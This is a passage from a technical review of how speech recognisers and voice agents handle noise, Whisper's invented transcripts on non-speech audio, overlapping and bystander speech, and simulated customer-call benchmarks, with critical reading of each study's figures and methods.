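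Having the model answer eight times and taking the majority answer cut the influence rates by roughly a quarter to a half, sometimes more, but took about eight times as much computation. Voting also raised accuracy, though unevenly. For Phi-4 on science questions, the accuracy gap between no audio and a real recording widened from 3.4 to 7.5 points because voting helped most when there was no audio.

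### Invented text on non-speech audio

A cascade avoids this problem if its recogniser returns an empty transcript when nobody is speaking, but Whisper often returns text. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of everyday sounds, synthetic noise and silence, and it produced text for 40.3% of them. The rate varied modestly by type of sound, from 31.4% for background noise to 48.9% for sounds whose source was ambiguous. Whisper sometimes transcribed animal noises as "meow" or "woof".

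Other studies of the same model have found lower and much higher rates. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) kept Whisper's built-in no-speech filter on. Zolkepli apparently measured the output without it.

| Study | Audio | Clips that produced text |
|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | Everyday sounds, synthetic noise and silence | 40.3% |
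| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | 44.25% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | City sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 76.08% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Mixed sounds (FSD50K) | 21.35% |
| Zolkepli | Mixed sounds (FSD50K) | 89.9% |
| Zolkepli | Music | 97.0% |
| Zolkepli | Quiet room tone | 61.9% |

Two of the rows use clips from FSD50K, a public sound collection, but their rates differ by a factor of four. The filter probably explains much of the gap, though the two rows also use different selections of clips. The rates also depend on what counts as text. Zolkepli counts only outputs that contain words, and all three of his rates rise to 100% if a lone full stop counts too.

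A larger model can produce text from noise more often than a smaller one. On the city sounds, Whisper small did so for 12.33% of clips, about a sixth of the rate for large-v3.

#### Why Whisper writes when nobody speaks

"Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of the invented outputs that Barański and colleagues collected, which also included subtitle credits. They attribute this to Whisper's training on video transcripts, where such phrases are common.

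As a check, Whisper's software discards the text if the decoder gives the marker for segments without speech a probability above 0.6. But Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala point out that this check relies on the same decoder that writes the text. According to Zolkepli, some software for running the model at scale, such as vLLM, doesn't offer the check.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that a linear boundary in the encoder's internal values could separate hallucinated cases from others, more clearly in the deeper layers. So the decoder already receives part of the information it needs to output no text, but seems to use it poorly.

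#### Short sounds and long gaps

The effect of a sudden sound depends on whether the recogniser receives it alone or with speech. Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 non-speech files to set lengths and played them to Whisper without speech. They also added such sounds before or after 80 spoken sentences that Whisper normally transcribed correctly, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 9 decibels. In some versions, the noise also overlapped the speech.

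| Length of the sound | Sound alone | Attached to speech | Attached, with noise over the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% |

Each percentage is the share of files with invented text. For files with speech, the count included only repeated text and known stock phrases, so it would have missed any other invented text.

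If a pan lid falls while someone is talking, the bang may cover a word, but it will rarely make Whisper add a stock phrase. If a voice activity detector misclassifies the bang as speech and sends it to Whisper alone, Whisper will invent text about half the time. That rate may be too high for an average sound, because these 200 files produced text 70.5% of the time at their original lengths, well above the rate for the whole collection.

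Long gaps in speech are a bigger danger in ordinary recordings than overlapping noise, which made little difference. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, and it invented text noticeably more often in files longer than that. Even silence attached to speech produced invented text in 17.1% of files, compared with 21.1% for other sounds.

Gaps affect some speakers more than others. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. By Zolkepli's account, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia. Those results are now dated, but the later tests show that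 large-v3 still has the underlying fault.

#### Attempts to reduce it

The simplest remedy is to remove non-speech audio before Whisper receives it. Whisper's word error rate was 104.8% on Barański and colleagues' sentences with attached sounds, mostly because it invented and repeated text. Filtering the audio with Silero, a good voice activity detector, reduced the rate to 8.0%, while WebRTC, an older detector, reduced it only to 68.3%. Neither detector would offer the same protection against babble or a television.

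Deleting known stock phrases and repetitions afterwards lowered the error rate to 17.1%, or to 6.5% when combined with Silero. The study used the same list of phrases to delete inventions and to detect them, so its finding that none remained was guaranteed. The list leaves out "thank you", the most common invented phrase, because people often do say it.

Other researchers change the model's internal values while it runs. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the decoder's values for non-speech clips that produced text with those for clips that did not. They identified a few directions in which the two groups differed most, then removed the values' components along those directions whenever Whisper assigned at least a small probability to no speech. For large-v3, the rate of producing text fell from 44.25% to 8.38% on environmental sounds and from 76.08% to 2.74% on city sounds. Aparin and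 colleagues adjusted the encoder's values instead and cut the rate for large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33%.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's method for suppressing text also discarded between 0.41% and 9.97% of genuine speech recordings across the models and test sets they tried. They suggest flagging doubtful segments for review instead of deleting them, which would help with stored recordings but is harder in a live conversation.

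Zolkepli found the same conflict in retrained models. A Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on non-speech audio, produced words for only 9.3% of the mixed sounds. But it also wrote less when someone was speaking, and recovered 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

To address this, he retrained large-v3 on non-speech audio and synthetic recordings of the stock phrases, so that the model would learn to transcribe "thank you for watching" only when it was spoken. The best version produced words on 2.4% of room-tone clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. On real recordings without voices, the rate fell from 99.9% to 47.8%. The 99.9% rate was so high partly because he had selected recordings on which Whisper failed.

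The same training without the spoken phrases produced fewer inventions on those recordings (15.0%), but the model then recovered only 51.1% of the phrases. The best version made more errors elsewhere, with its average character error rate across 58 languages rising from 30.5% to 39.8%. Zolkepli works for a company and built the benchmark himself, so an independent test would be useful.

### What mixed recordings leave out

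When testers add noise to a speech recording, the speaker never heard that noise. People in a noisy room speak louder and pronounce words differently, so their speech differs from the speech in the mixed recording. Speaking louder improves the signal-to-noise ratio in a real room, but shouting may also cause recognition errors, and tests on mixed recordings can't show which effect is larger.

Tests often leave out echo too. *VCB Bench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a Chinese test in which, where possible, the same speaker recorded the same text again under the difficult condition. Echo, fast speech and elderly speakers were among the most damaging conditions for most of the nine speech models tested. GLM-4-Voice's score fell from over 80 to below 40 under such conditions. A benchmark that only adds noise to an echo-free studio recording would miss the effect of echo.

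Most noise tests start with clean speech recordings, which can also hide failures. Zolkepli searched several public collections for clips on which Whisper either repeated itself at length or wrote words where a detector found no speech. Such clips made up 54.70% of a sample from AudioSet, which consists of unedited YouTube sound, compared with 0.41% of GigaSpeech, which includes YouTube and podcast audio that its makers had trimmed to the speech, and 0.05% of recordings of parliamentary speeches.

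Finally, the noise in these collections is whatever somebody happened to record, and nobody chose it to do harm.

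## Controlled tests with overlapping speech and related distractors

Fan noise can mask the user's words, but a second person's speech also contains words that the recogniser may transcribe instead. Suppose the user says "turn off the kitchen lights" while someone at the table says "leave them on until eight". A recogniser could transcribe the second sentence perfectly and still be wrong, because the user never said it.

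If a user says "turn off the lights" while another person says "leave them on until eight", the recogniser may fail in three ways. It may lose words and return "turn off the". It may mix the two speakers into a sentence that neither of them said, such as "turn off the lights until eight". Or it may transcribe the other person's sentence as if it were the user's. A voice agent may be able to detect lost or jumbled words and ask again. The third error is harder to detect because "leave them on until eight" is a sensible request, and nothing in the text shows that it came from the wrong person.

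### Lost words and mixed transcripts

Even short overlaps in speech cause recognizers to leave out words. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) reports a test that removed the pause between paired utterances and overlapped them by 0.2, 0.5 or 1 second. As the overlap grew, the error rate of a system built on Whisper-large rose from 27.8% to 46.2%. This was mainly because the system left out words, whereas Whisper tends to invent text when the audio contains only noise. The system's training data contained no overlapping speech, which probably made the omissions worse.

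*Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) found that when speakers overlapped in recordings made around young children, Whisper typically transcribed the loudest speaker's words. Errors became more likely as the second speaker came closer in loudness to the first. These findings come from a manual review of 200 utterances in ordinary recordings, not from a controlled test.

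*Who Spoke What When?* (2026) reports that one system often transcribed only the dominant speaker during overlaps and left out short replies spoken entirely during that person's speech. Those omissions are errors in meeting minutes, but a voice agent should ignore the quieter voice if the dominant speaker is the user. If a television is louder than the user, the same behavior is a serious failure because the agent transcribes the television instead of the user.

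Casual group conversation is much harder to transcribe than two utterances that overlap for a second. For *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark*, Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues (2025) recorded several unscripted conversations in one room, with overlap of up to 100%. Their audio-only systems had word error rates above 100%.

A system may also detect speech without identifying the speaker. *MS-Bench* (2026) reports that the tested systems assigned 71–93% of overlapped speech to at least one speaker, but only 31–63% to the correct one. They confused similar voices more often, even when speech did not overlap.

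### White noise, music and other talkers

To compare a second voice with other interference, researchers need to use the same questions and models in every condition. In *VOCALBENCH-DF*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) had synthetic voices read 2,300 general-knowledge questions to 22 speech models. They mixed in white noise, music or unrelated speech from other people, and calculated each model's accuracy as a share of its accuracy on clean audio.

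Their summary makes white noise look no worse than other talkers. But it compares white noise at −25 decibels with talkers at −15, so the noise was much weaker. The fuller results allow a better comparison for 18 open models, whose averages are:

| Level of the interference | White noise | Music | Other talkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 dB | not tested | 99% | 93% |
| −15 dB | 63% | 97% | 87% |
| −10 dB | not tested | 93% | 78% |

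Liu and colleagues do not state what these decibel values are relative to. If they are relative to the speech, −15 decibels means a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels.

White noise did by far the most damage at the one level where white noise, music and speech were all tested. Energetic masking would explain this, since white noise has energy at every frequency all the time, while music and speech leave gaps. Other talkers did more damage than music at every level. This may be because of their words, or because a voice covers the frequencies of another voice more closely than most music does. The study did not test an unintelligible version of the talkers, such as reversed speech, which could separate the two explanations.

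The damage also depended heavily on the system. With other talkers at −10 decibels, a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and GPT-4o kept 89% of its accuracy on clean audio. Replacing Whisper with an older wav2vec recogniser reduced this to 51%. Five LLaMA-Omni2 models, which use Whisper large-v3's encoder, kept only 65–72%. The encoder therefore probably preserved enough of the question in many cases, but the later parts of the LLaMA-Omni2 models failed to use it. Their language models are also smaller than GPT-4o and may be worse at guessing a question from fragments. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier.

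A wrong answer in this test could come from a lost word, a mixed-up question or a reply to the other talker. Liu and colleagues did not count these causes separately.

### Interruptions that fit the conversation

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Still Between Us?*, studied third-party interruptions without lost words as a factor. In these interruptions, someone breaks in on the user or speaks just after them. In their example, the user asks, "Should we order the new pasta?" and a companion says, "No, let's just get the usual." If an assistant misses the change of voice, the exchange looks like one person changing their mind.

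The researchers generated 26 kinds of interruption, from helpful corrections to off-topic remarks, and had synthetic voices speak them. They kept only the test clips that Whisper large-v3 transcribed without error, so even when an assistant failed on a clip, another model could recognise every word in it.

The companion's interruptions are sometimes useful, so Lee and colleagues wrote rules for the assistant. It should consider an interruption that helps with the user's request, for example by correcting a mistake or pointing out that a plan is impossible, and ignore anything else. A language model judged whether each answer followed the rules.

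A second test used conversations that would also make sense as one person talking. The researchers made another version by synthesising the whole text in the user's voice, which kept the words but removed the interruption. An assistant should respond differently to the two versions if it uses the voices, but it can't if it relies on the text alone.

| Model | Followed the rules when a second person interrupted (higher is better) | Treated one speaker as an interruption (lower is better) |
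|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 21% | 9% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 22% | 13% |
| VITA-Audio-7B | 21% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 24% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B trained on interruptions | 82% | 86% |
| The same, plus ordinary single-speaker conversations | 82% | 67% |
| The same, plus interruption texts in one voice | 83% | 16% |

The first five models look good in the last column only because they seldom react to interruptions. GPT-4o-audio gave nearly the same answer to both versions of a conversation, with a wording overlap of 0.93, where 1 means identical. Overlap alone is an unreliable guide, however, since Qwen3-Omni's was only 0.39 and it followed the rules least often.

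The first column exaggerates how badly the existing assistants behaved, because they had never seen the rules that the trained models had learned. On a separate five-point scale for helpfulness, GPT-4o-audio scored 4.06 when someone interrupted, almost as high as the fully trained model's 4.16. Treating "let's just get the usual" as the user's decision will often produce a usable answer, but not when the two people disagree and only one of them has the right to decide.

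#### Judging by text instead of voice

The three trained models show how easily a system can learn to rely on the wrong cue. After training on interruptions alone, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the rules 82% of the time but also reported an interruption in 86% of the clips with one speaker. It had learned that phrases such as "no, wait" usually indicate a second person, and it made little use of the voice.

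Adding ordinary conversations with one speaker reduced the false alarms only to 67%. The transcripts of those conversations rarely read like interruptions, so the model could still tell most of its training examples apart by their wording. The false alarms fell to 16% when Lee and colleagues added interruption texts spoken entirely in the user's voice. The same words then appeared under two labels, so the model could only tell them apart by sound.

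Training on interruptions alone also damaged other abilities. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 80.4% to 66.8%. The full training mixture restored it to 80.0%.

Instructions were much less effective than training. The researchers told the original Qwen2.5-Omni that several people were in the room and whether to use or ignore the second speaker's remark. Although this did half the task for the model, the share of answers that followed the rules rose only from 24% to 37%. Most of the gain came from the model ignoring second remarks indiscriminately, and its helpfulness fell slightly.

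On 100 real recordings from meetings, a television comedy and the researchers' own sessions, the fully trained model followed the rules 60% of the time, compared with 17% before training. It scored 83% on the synthetic clips, so Lee and colleagues' claim that the 60% result confirms the model did not overfit to synthetic speech seems too strong. The real recordings also all contained interruptions, so a model that expected an interruption in every clip could have done well on them.

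### Bystanders in a shared conversation

*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent assistants on 1,152 short scenes, half in English and half in Mandarin. Each scene has two or three people in a setting such as a kitchen, shop or office. The voices are synthetic and the scripts are fixed. At the end of each scene, someone asks the assistant for something, and the right response depends on who said what earlier. For example, a mother may have told the assistant to keep a birthday present secret from the person who now asks about it.

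Xiong and colleagues tested 12 models, some of them with more than one reasoning setting. They ran two additional tests with speech that was not meant for the assistant. In one, a bystander made an unrelated remark while the assistant was answering, and the assistant had to carry on correctly. In the other, the researchers cut the scene off after a remark between two people, when the assistant should have stayed silent. These are the English results for the models that had scores in both tests:

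| Model | Answer stayed correct after a bystander's remark | Spoke before anyone addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.5% | 21.5% |
| GPT Realtime 2.1, highest reasoning setting tested | 83.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT Realtime 2.1, medium reasoning | 81.5% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT Audio 1.5 | 70.2% | 52.4% |
| GPT Audio | 64.1% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 4-12B, with reasoning | 60.9% | 66.1% |
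| Gemma 4-12B, without reasoning | 57.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 43.6% | 92.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro fully met the requirements of only 66.8% of the English scenes, so its 86.5% is presumably a share of the scenes it had already got right. It did worse in Mandarin, with 74.6%. The first test also doesn't measure masking for every model. Models that take turns received the remark as a new turn after the first 15% of their answer, with no other voice overlapping it, so their scores measure how easily a clearly audible but irrelevant remark diverts them.

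To test whether the models' errors came from mishearing or from poor judgment, the researchers took the scenes about secrets and about who may authorise an action, and replaced the audio with a transcript that named each speaker. Gemma 4-12B gained 42 to 47 percentage points, so its main difficulty was working out who had said what. The two Gemini models gained at most 10.4 points and still failed 10–22% of the scenes, so better hearing alone would not have fixed those failures.

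#### When the overlaid voice has the answer

In most tests the second voice is a distractor, but in one set of *MSI-Bench* scenes the requested fact occurs only in speech that the researchers laid over the main conversation. In one scene, a neighbour mentions that outdoor music now has to stop at nine. The host, busy with chicken wings that need ten more minutes, asks the assistant to switch off the speaker at the time he half heard. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose nine o'clock and Gemma 4-12B chose ten.

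For 96 English scenes of this kind, Xiong and colleagues set the overlaid voice at seven levels, from 8 decibels louder than the main conversation to 8 decibels quieter. Three hired listeners did the same task.

| | Overlaid voice 8 dB louder | Overlaid voice 8 dB quieter |
|---|---|---|
| Human listeners recovered the fact | 98.5% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered the fact | 62.5% | 15.6% |
| Three model configurations together gave a fact from the main conversation instead | 6.9% | 18.4% |

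People did far better than Gemini when the overlaid voice was loud, but no better when it was quiet. At −8 decibels, the main conversation probably masked too much of the voice for anyone to do well. At +8 decibels, people recovered almost everything, so masking can't explain why Gemini missed more than a third of the facts.

The last row combines Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT Audio 1.5 and GPT Realtime 2.1, with 288 answers at each level. The number of answers that gave the wrong speaker's fact rose from 20 to 53. Kidd's listeners made a similar mistake when they reported words from a competing voice. The counts of 20 and 53 may not be exact, because the source of an error can be ambiguous. In the garden scene, Xiong and colleagues attribute Gemma's "ten" to the wings, but a guest by the fence also asks, "Nine, not ten?"

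When an assistant can't hear a fact, its response should indicate that. GPT Realtime 2.1's responses did so for between 42% and 56% of its misses at every level. Gemini 3.1 Pro's did so for 44.4% of its misses at +8 decibels but only 6.2% at −8. It gave unsupported answers in about 20 of the 96 scenes at +8 decibels and about 76 at −8. This increase may matter more to users than the drop in accuracy, since a confident wrong time gives them no reason to repeat the request.

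### Intelligibility and energy

To test whether intelligible speech interferes with recognition more than its energy alone would, an experiment has to remove the meaning and keep the sound otherwise the same. Kidd and colleagues came close to this with human listeners. The closest attempt with machines is a small simulation by Bleeck. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, an intelligible voice made a recogniser more uncertain than steady noise did, but the same voice no longer did so once he scrambled it.

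Bleeck calls the difference pure informational masking. His scrambling randomised the timing of the voice's components between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz. This made the words unintelligible, but it also smoothed out the rises and falls in loudness in that range, so either change could have caused the difference.

The difference was also small. His entropy measure covers the 31 symbols the recogniser can choose from, leaving out the CTC blank:

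$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{31} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of symbol $i$. If all 31 symbols were equally likely, the entropy would reach its maximum of $\log_2 31$, or about 4.95. The entropies for the intelligible voice and the steady noise differed by about 0.05, roughly 1% of that maximum.

A more basic problem is that entropy is low whenever the recogniser transcribes confidently, even if it transcribes the wrong person. Bleeck credits glimpsing for the intelligible voice's advantage over its scrambled version at 0 decibels, but the recogniser might equally have been transcribing the competitor. Counting the words it transcribed from each speaker would distinguish between these explanations.

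Tests without overlapping voices provide better evidence. In *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026), five audio models answered questions about everyday sounds, such as which came first, in recordings that also contained a voice making a true or false claim about them. In the questions about order, the misleading speech began after all the sounds had ended, so it could not have masked them. Accuracy still fell substantially for all five models.

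These models had to identify sounds, not a user's request, and it is not unreasonable to give some weight to what a speaker claims. The effect also varied with the question. On a related task about the timing of sounds, Audio Flamingo Next scored higher when the speech conflicted with the sounds (84.1%) than when it agreed with them (73.9%). These results and the interruptions in *Still Between Us?* make it fairly clear that intelligible speech can mislead a question-answering system even when it doesn't mask other sounds. They don't show that it makes a recogniser mistranscribe words that are otherwise audible.

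### Similarity of meaning

There is little direct evidence that a background voice is more harmful when its words would make sense as a request, though one saying "leave them on until eight" ought to be more harmful than one reading out football results. In the interruption test in *MSI-Bench*, every bystander's remark was irrelevant to the task. Lee and colleagues used both relevant and irrelevant remarks, but their rules require different responses to the two, so a difference in scores would not measure how distracting each kind was.

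*AAD-LLM* (2025) comes closest to the required design. It describes a system that uses a listener's brain activity to work out which of two talkers they are following, then answers questions about that talker's speech. A model could often pick the right talker without the brain data, because only one of them was talking about the subject of the question. The researchers therefore replaced the background speech with new speech of roughly the same length in words, on the same subject but giving a different answer.

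This removes relevance as a clue. But a new sentence changes the sounds and pauses as well as the meaning, so it may also cover different parts of the target. Averaging over many sentences would reduce this problem. Changing the loudness instead, as many studies do, can't isolate meaning, because a louder voice is both easier to understand and better at covering the target. *One Waveform, Two Stories* acknowledges this limitation. In its tests, models followed the spoken claim about a sound's identity 11.9 to 25.0 percentage points more often when the speech was 10 decibels above the other sounds than when it was 10 decibels below.

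No study has yet isolated how speech recognition is affected when a bystander says something similar in meaning to the user's request. A suitable experiment would keep the request, the bystander's voice, the timing and the signal-to-noise ratio fixed, and vary whether the bystander's sentences are unrelated to the request, related to it or contradict it. It would count the user's words missing from the transcript separately from words taken from the bystander.

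For systems that only give an answer, researchers could borrow a method from Zhang, Li and Du (2026), who deleted each sound from a mixture in turn and measured how much the model's score for its answer changed (*Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*). Deleting the user's speech and the bystander's speech in turn would show whose words the answer depended on. Zhang, Li and Du tested the method only on mixtures of sounds such as footsteps and creaking doors, with no competing speech.

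## Simulated calls with complete voice agents

Suppose a customer asks a voice agent to send a package to fifteen Oak Street, and noise covers the end of the number. If the agent hears "fifty" and places the order, the package goes to the wrong house. If it first asks the customer to repeat the number, the noise delays the order by only a few seconds.

Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*, use this example to separate three tasks for an agent. It has to recognize what was said, "fifteen" or "fifty". It has to identify who said it, since a bystander's "fifty" might replace the customer's "fifteen" even if the agent recognizes both words correctly. It also has to act at the right time. If the customer says "fifty, sorry, fifteen" and noise covers the start of the correction, the agent may place the order before it receives the second number.

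A transcript test mostly measures which words the system recognized. To see all three kinds of failure, researchers need a conversation in which the agent can do something wrong.

### How a simulated call works

In a simulated call, a program plays the customer. A language model writes each of the customer's turns based on a goal, some personal details and a manner of speaking. A synthetic voice speaks the words, and software mixes in noise before the audio reaches the agent. The agent can look up and change records in a test database. When the call ends, software compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced.

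*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) contains 278 such tasks, covering a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The simulated caller and the agent exchange audio in 200-millisecond slices, so both can talk at once. The caller reads a transcript of the agent's speech instead of listening to it, so the caller can't mishear the agent and distort the results.

This way of scoring penalizes errors much more heavily than an error rate does. If a task depends on ten details and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes about 90% of calls ($0.99^{10}$). If noise lowers accuracy on each detail by one point, to 98%, completion falls by about nine points, to about 82%.

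### Bursts, coughs and asides

Ray and colleagues tested three speech-to-speech models under two sets of conditions. The clean calls had American accents and telephone-quality audio without noise. The realistic calls had varied accents and background noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 15 decibels. A dog bark, car horn or similar burst came about once a minute, at −5 to +10 decibels. Some audio went missing or sounded muffled. The caller also coughed, interrupted, murmured "mm-hmm" and said things like "hold on" to someone else.

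Task completion fell from 51% to 38% for xAI's Grok, from 49% to 35% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 and from 31% to 26% for Google's Gemini Live 2.5. When given the same tasks as text, GPT-5 completed 85%, so most of the gap between text and voice existed before noise was added.

To find out which conditions mattered, the team added them separately to the 114 shop tasks:

| Condition | Gemini Live 2.5 | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Grok |
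|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise, bursts, lost and muffled audio | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions, coughs, murmurs and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| Everything together | 30% | 45% | 39% |

The noise made little difference. A drop of two to four points is only about two to five calls out of 114, and Grok gained four points when the caller coughed and interrupted, presumably by chance. These runs therefore don't establish that this kind of noise was harmful by itself. Accents lowered the scores of two models more, but each accent used a different synthetic voice, which may explain some of the effect.

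Coughs and asides test whether the agent knows when to act. Ray and colleagues scored how the agents behaved in the realistic calls:

| Model | Replied or gave way when it should | Ignored coughs, murmurs and asides | Interruptions per 100 caller turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 100% | 6% | 14 |
| Grok | 83% | 57% | 84 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 69% | 54% | 21 |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 never missed its turn, but it also reacted to nearly everything else. Gemini's 54% may be partly due to the slowness that also made it miss replies, since an agent that is slow to react to anything will ignore more coughs. The scoring is also strict. In one call, the customer said "Give me a moment" to someone else, and the agent's reply, "Sure, take your time", counted as an error. Few customers would mind that reply, but an agent that stops mid-sentence because someone sneezed would be more annoying.

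Two reviewers then examined 48 failed calls on tasks that most of the models could complete in clean conditions but not in realistic ones. They blamed the agent for 43 of the failures, including 16 transcription errors and 16 reasoning errors. Calls often got stuck at the identity check because the agent could not get a name or email address right, even when the caller spelled it out.

### Exact names and numbers

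Ray and Barres (2026), in *Tau-Elicitation*, reduced the call to that one step. In most of their 200 tasks, the agent has to collect a single missing item, such as an email address, and store it exactly. The simulated caller cooperates fully, spelling accurately on request and correcting mistakes that the agent reads back. An agent working in text completed all 200 tasks correctly.

Each voice agent tried every task three times. One call was ordinary, one had heavy noise (background at 10 decibels, plus bursts, lost audio and muffling), and one had a caller who interrupted, murmured and restarted sentences. The share of tasks that an agent got right all three times ranged from 14% to 41%. Across all agents, this share was 60% for dates and 47% for phone numbers, but only 2% for names of medicines. A recogniser has few possibilities to choose from when the expected answer is a date, whereas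 an unfamiliar medicine name could be almost any string of sounds.

The agents often noticed a possible error but failed to correct it. Grok's first attempt at an item was wrong 42% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's 65% and GPT-Realtime-2's 69%. When the agents checked a wrong item by reading it back or asking for the spelling, only 24–37% of those errors were corrected. Only Grok checked more often in noise. Prompting the agents to follow a fixed routine of spelling and reading back raised the share of tasks completed correctly all three times by 14 to 31 percentage points and added 21 to 28 seconds to a call.

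Noise accounts for less of the drop in successful tasks than the design suggests. With the fixed routine, GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest reasoning setting got about 151 of the 200 tasks right in an ordinary run, but only 103 right in all three ordinary runs. Replacing two of those runs with the noisy and the interrupted calls lowered the number to 77. Repetition alone therefore removed about 48 tasks and the harder conditions another 26, though some of those 26 may be due to a change in the caller's voice.

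### Television

Ray and colleagues used several recordings as background noise, including a busy street and television news, and reported one figure for all of them. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, reported results for each background separately and found large differences between them.

Their benchmark, VAmoS Energy, put 14 voice agents on the billing line of an imaginary electricity company. Each caller made two to four requests, for example to record a payment and switch to paperless billing. To pass, an agent had to keep the account closed until it had verified the caller, make exactly the right changes in the right order, and state the required figures. Meyer and colleagues ran 4,200 calls and discarded 402 in which the benchmark itself had gone wrong, mostly because the simulated caller had departed from its script. The other 3,798 gave these results:

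| Background | Calls completed |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

The television sound was a recording of a technology news programme. Nine of the 14 agents completed fewer than 5% of the calls that contained it. In the call logs, agents mistook the broadcast for the caller, answered it, or cancelled their own replies. If the presenter's voice repeatedly triggers the barge-in mechanism, an agent may never finish reading an email address aloud, which this benchmark requires for a pass when the caller wants paperless bills.

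The sound was probably not very loud. The researchers set every background to 0.3% of a fixed reference for speech energy, or about 25 decibels below it ($10\log_{10}0.003 \approx -25$). This isn't a true signal-to-noise ratio, because the caller's voice may have been louder or quieter than the reference. But street noise at the same setting did no measurable harm, so the television probably didn't cause failures by drowning out the caller's words. The agents seem to have failed because they followed the wrong voice or stopped at the wrong time.

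#### How far to trust the 8.6%

Each task ran three times per agent, with the background rotating between runs, so no task was tested with all four backgrounds, and the backgrounds were not all tested on the same tasks. The television background could by chance have been paired with harder tasks. Every agent got the same pairings, so averaging over the 14 agents would not remove the problem. A gap of a few points means little here, since agents scored higher with street noise than with silence.

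The number of requests strongly affected difficulty, with completion falling from 56.3% for two requests to 23.8% for four, but it probably does not explain a gap of 30 points. Even if every television call had contained four requests, the expected completion rate would be far above 8.6%.

The set-ups are a more serious limitation. Meyer and colleagues connected the agents themselves, running OpenAI's Realtime models without noise reduction and the Vapi platform with its noise removal switched off. A more careful deployment might do better, though perhaps not much better against a television, because the noise filter tested in *The Voice on the Line* made an agent react to background voices more often. Meyer and colleagues all work for Veris AI, which developed the simulation platform and has a commercial interest in showing that agents need this sort of test.

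The result also looks hard to reconcile with the drop of two to four points in *τ-Voice*, whose noise was, if anything, louder. Pooling calls with different noise recordings may explain part of the gap. If a quarter of those calls had the television recording, a loss of 30 points in that quarter would lower the overall rate by only seven or eight points. With just 114 tasks, a true drop of that size could easily be measured as four points.

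Callers would be poor judges of whether a call succeeded. Meyer and colleagues' simulated caller declared itself satisfied at the end of 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those calls had failed. A caller who hears "your payment is recorded" cannot tell that the agent recorded the wrong amount or recorded nothing.

### Pairing clean and noisy calls

Ivry and colleagues argue that a test should give an agent the same task twice, once with the original recording and once with a degraded copy, and report the difference. Each run starts a fresh conversation, and the simulated user follows the same rules for answering questions in both. In their delivery example, the degraded copy replaces "fifteen" with silence.

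Ivry and colleagues would also score more than the final state of the records. An agent that sends an order to the wrong address, then cancels it and sends a correct one, reaches the goal but still fails, because their rules prohibit placing a wrong order. An agent that guesses the missing number correctly also fails. The proposal counts the extra turns the user needed as well, since an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by asking about everything three times. Ivry and colleagues have not yet run such a test, and the numbers in their worked example are invented.

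Pairing a clean call with a noisy one has two difficulties. Only the user's opening words can be identical in both recordings, because everything after that depends on the agent's replies. Outcomes also vary when the conditions stay the same. In Ray and Barres's three ordinary runs of the same GPT model, 86 of the 200 tasks had different outcomes from one run to another. A single clean call and a single noisy call can't show whether the noise made the difference, so each condition needs several runs.

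*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. It tested 12 agents on calls to an airline, a healthcare personnel office and a computer help desk. For each of 90 scenarios, it took the difference between the average of three calls with coffee-shop noise and the average of five clean calls. The benchmark's default signal-to-noise ratio is 15 decibels.

| Change from clean calls | Seven cascades | Three speech-to-speech models |
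|---|---|---|
| Task completion, with café noise | −10 points | −4 points |
| Task completion, with a French accent | −10 points | No significant drop for any model |
| Task completion, with both | −19 points | Within 5 points |
| Timing of replies (scale of 0 to 1), with café noise | −0.12 | −0.08 |

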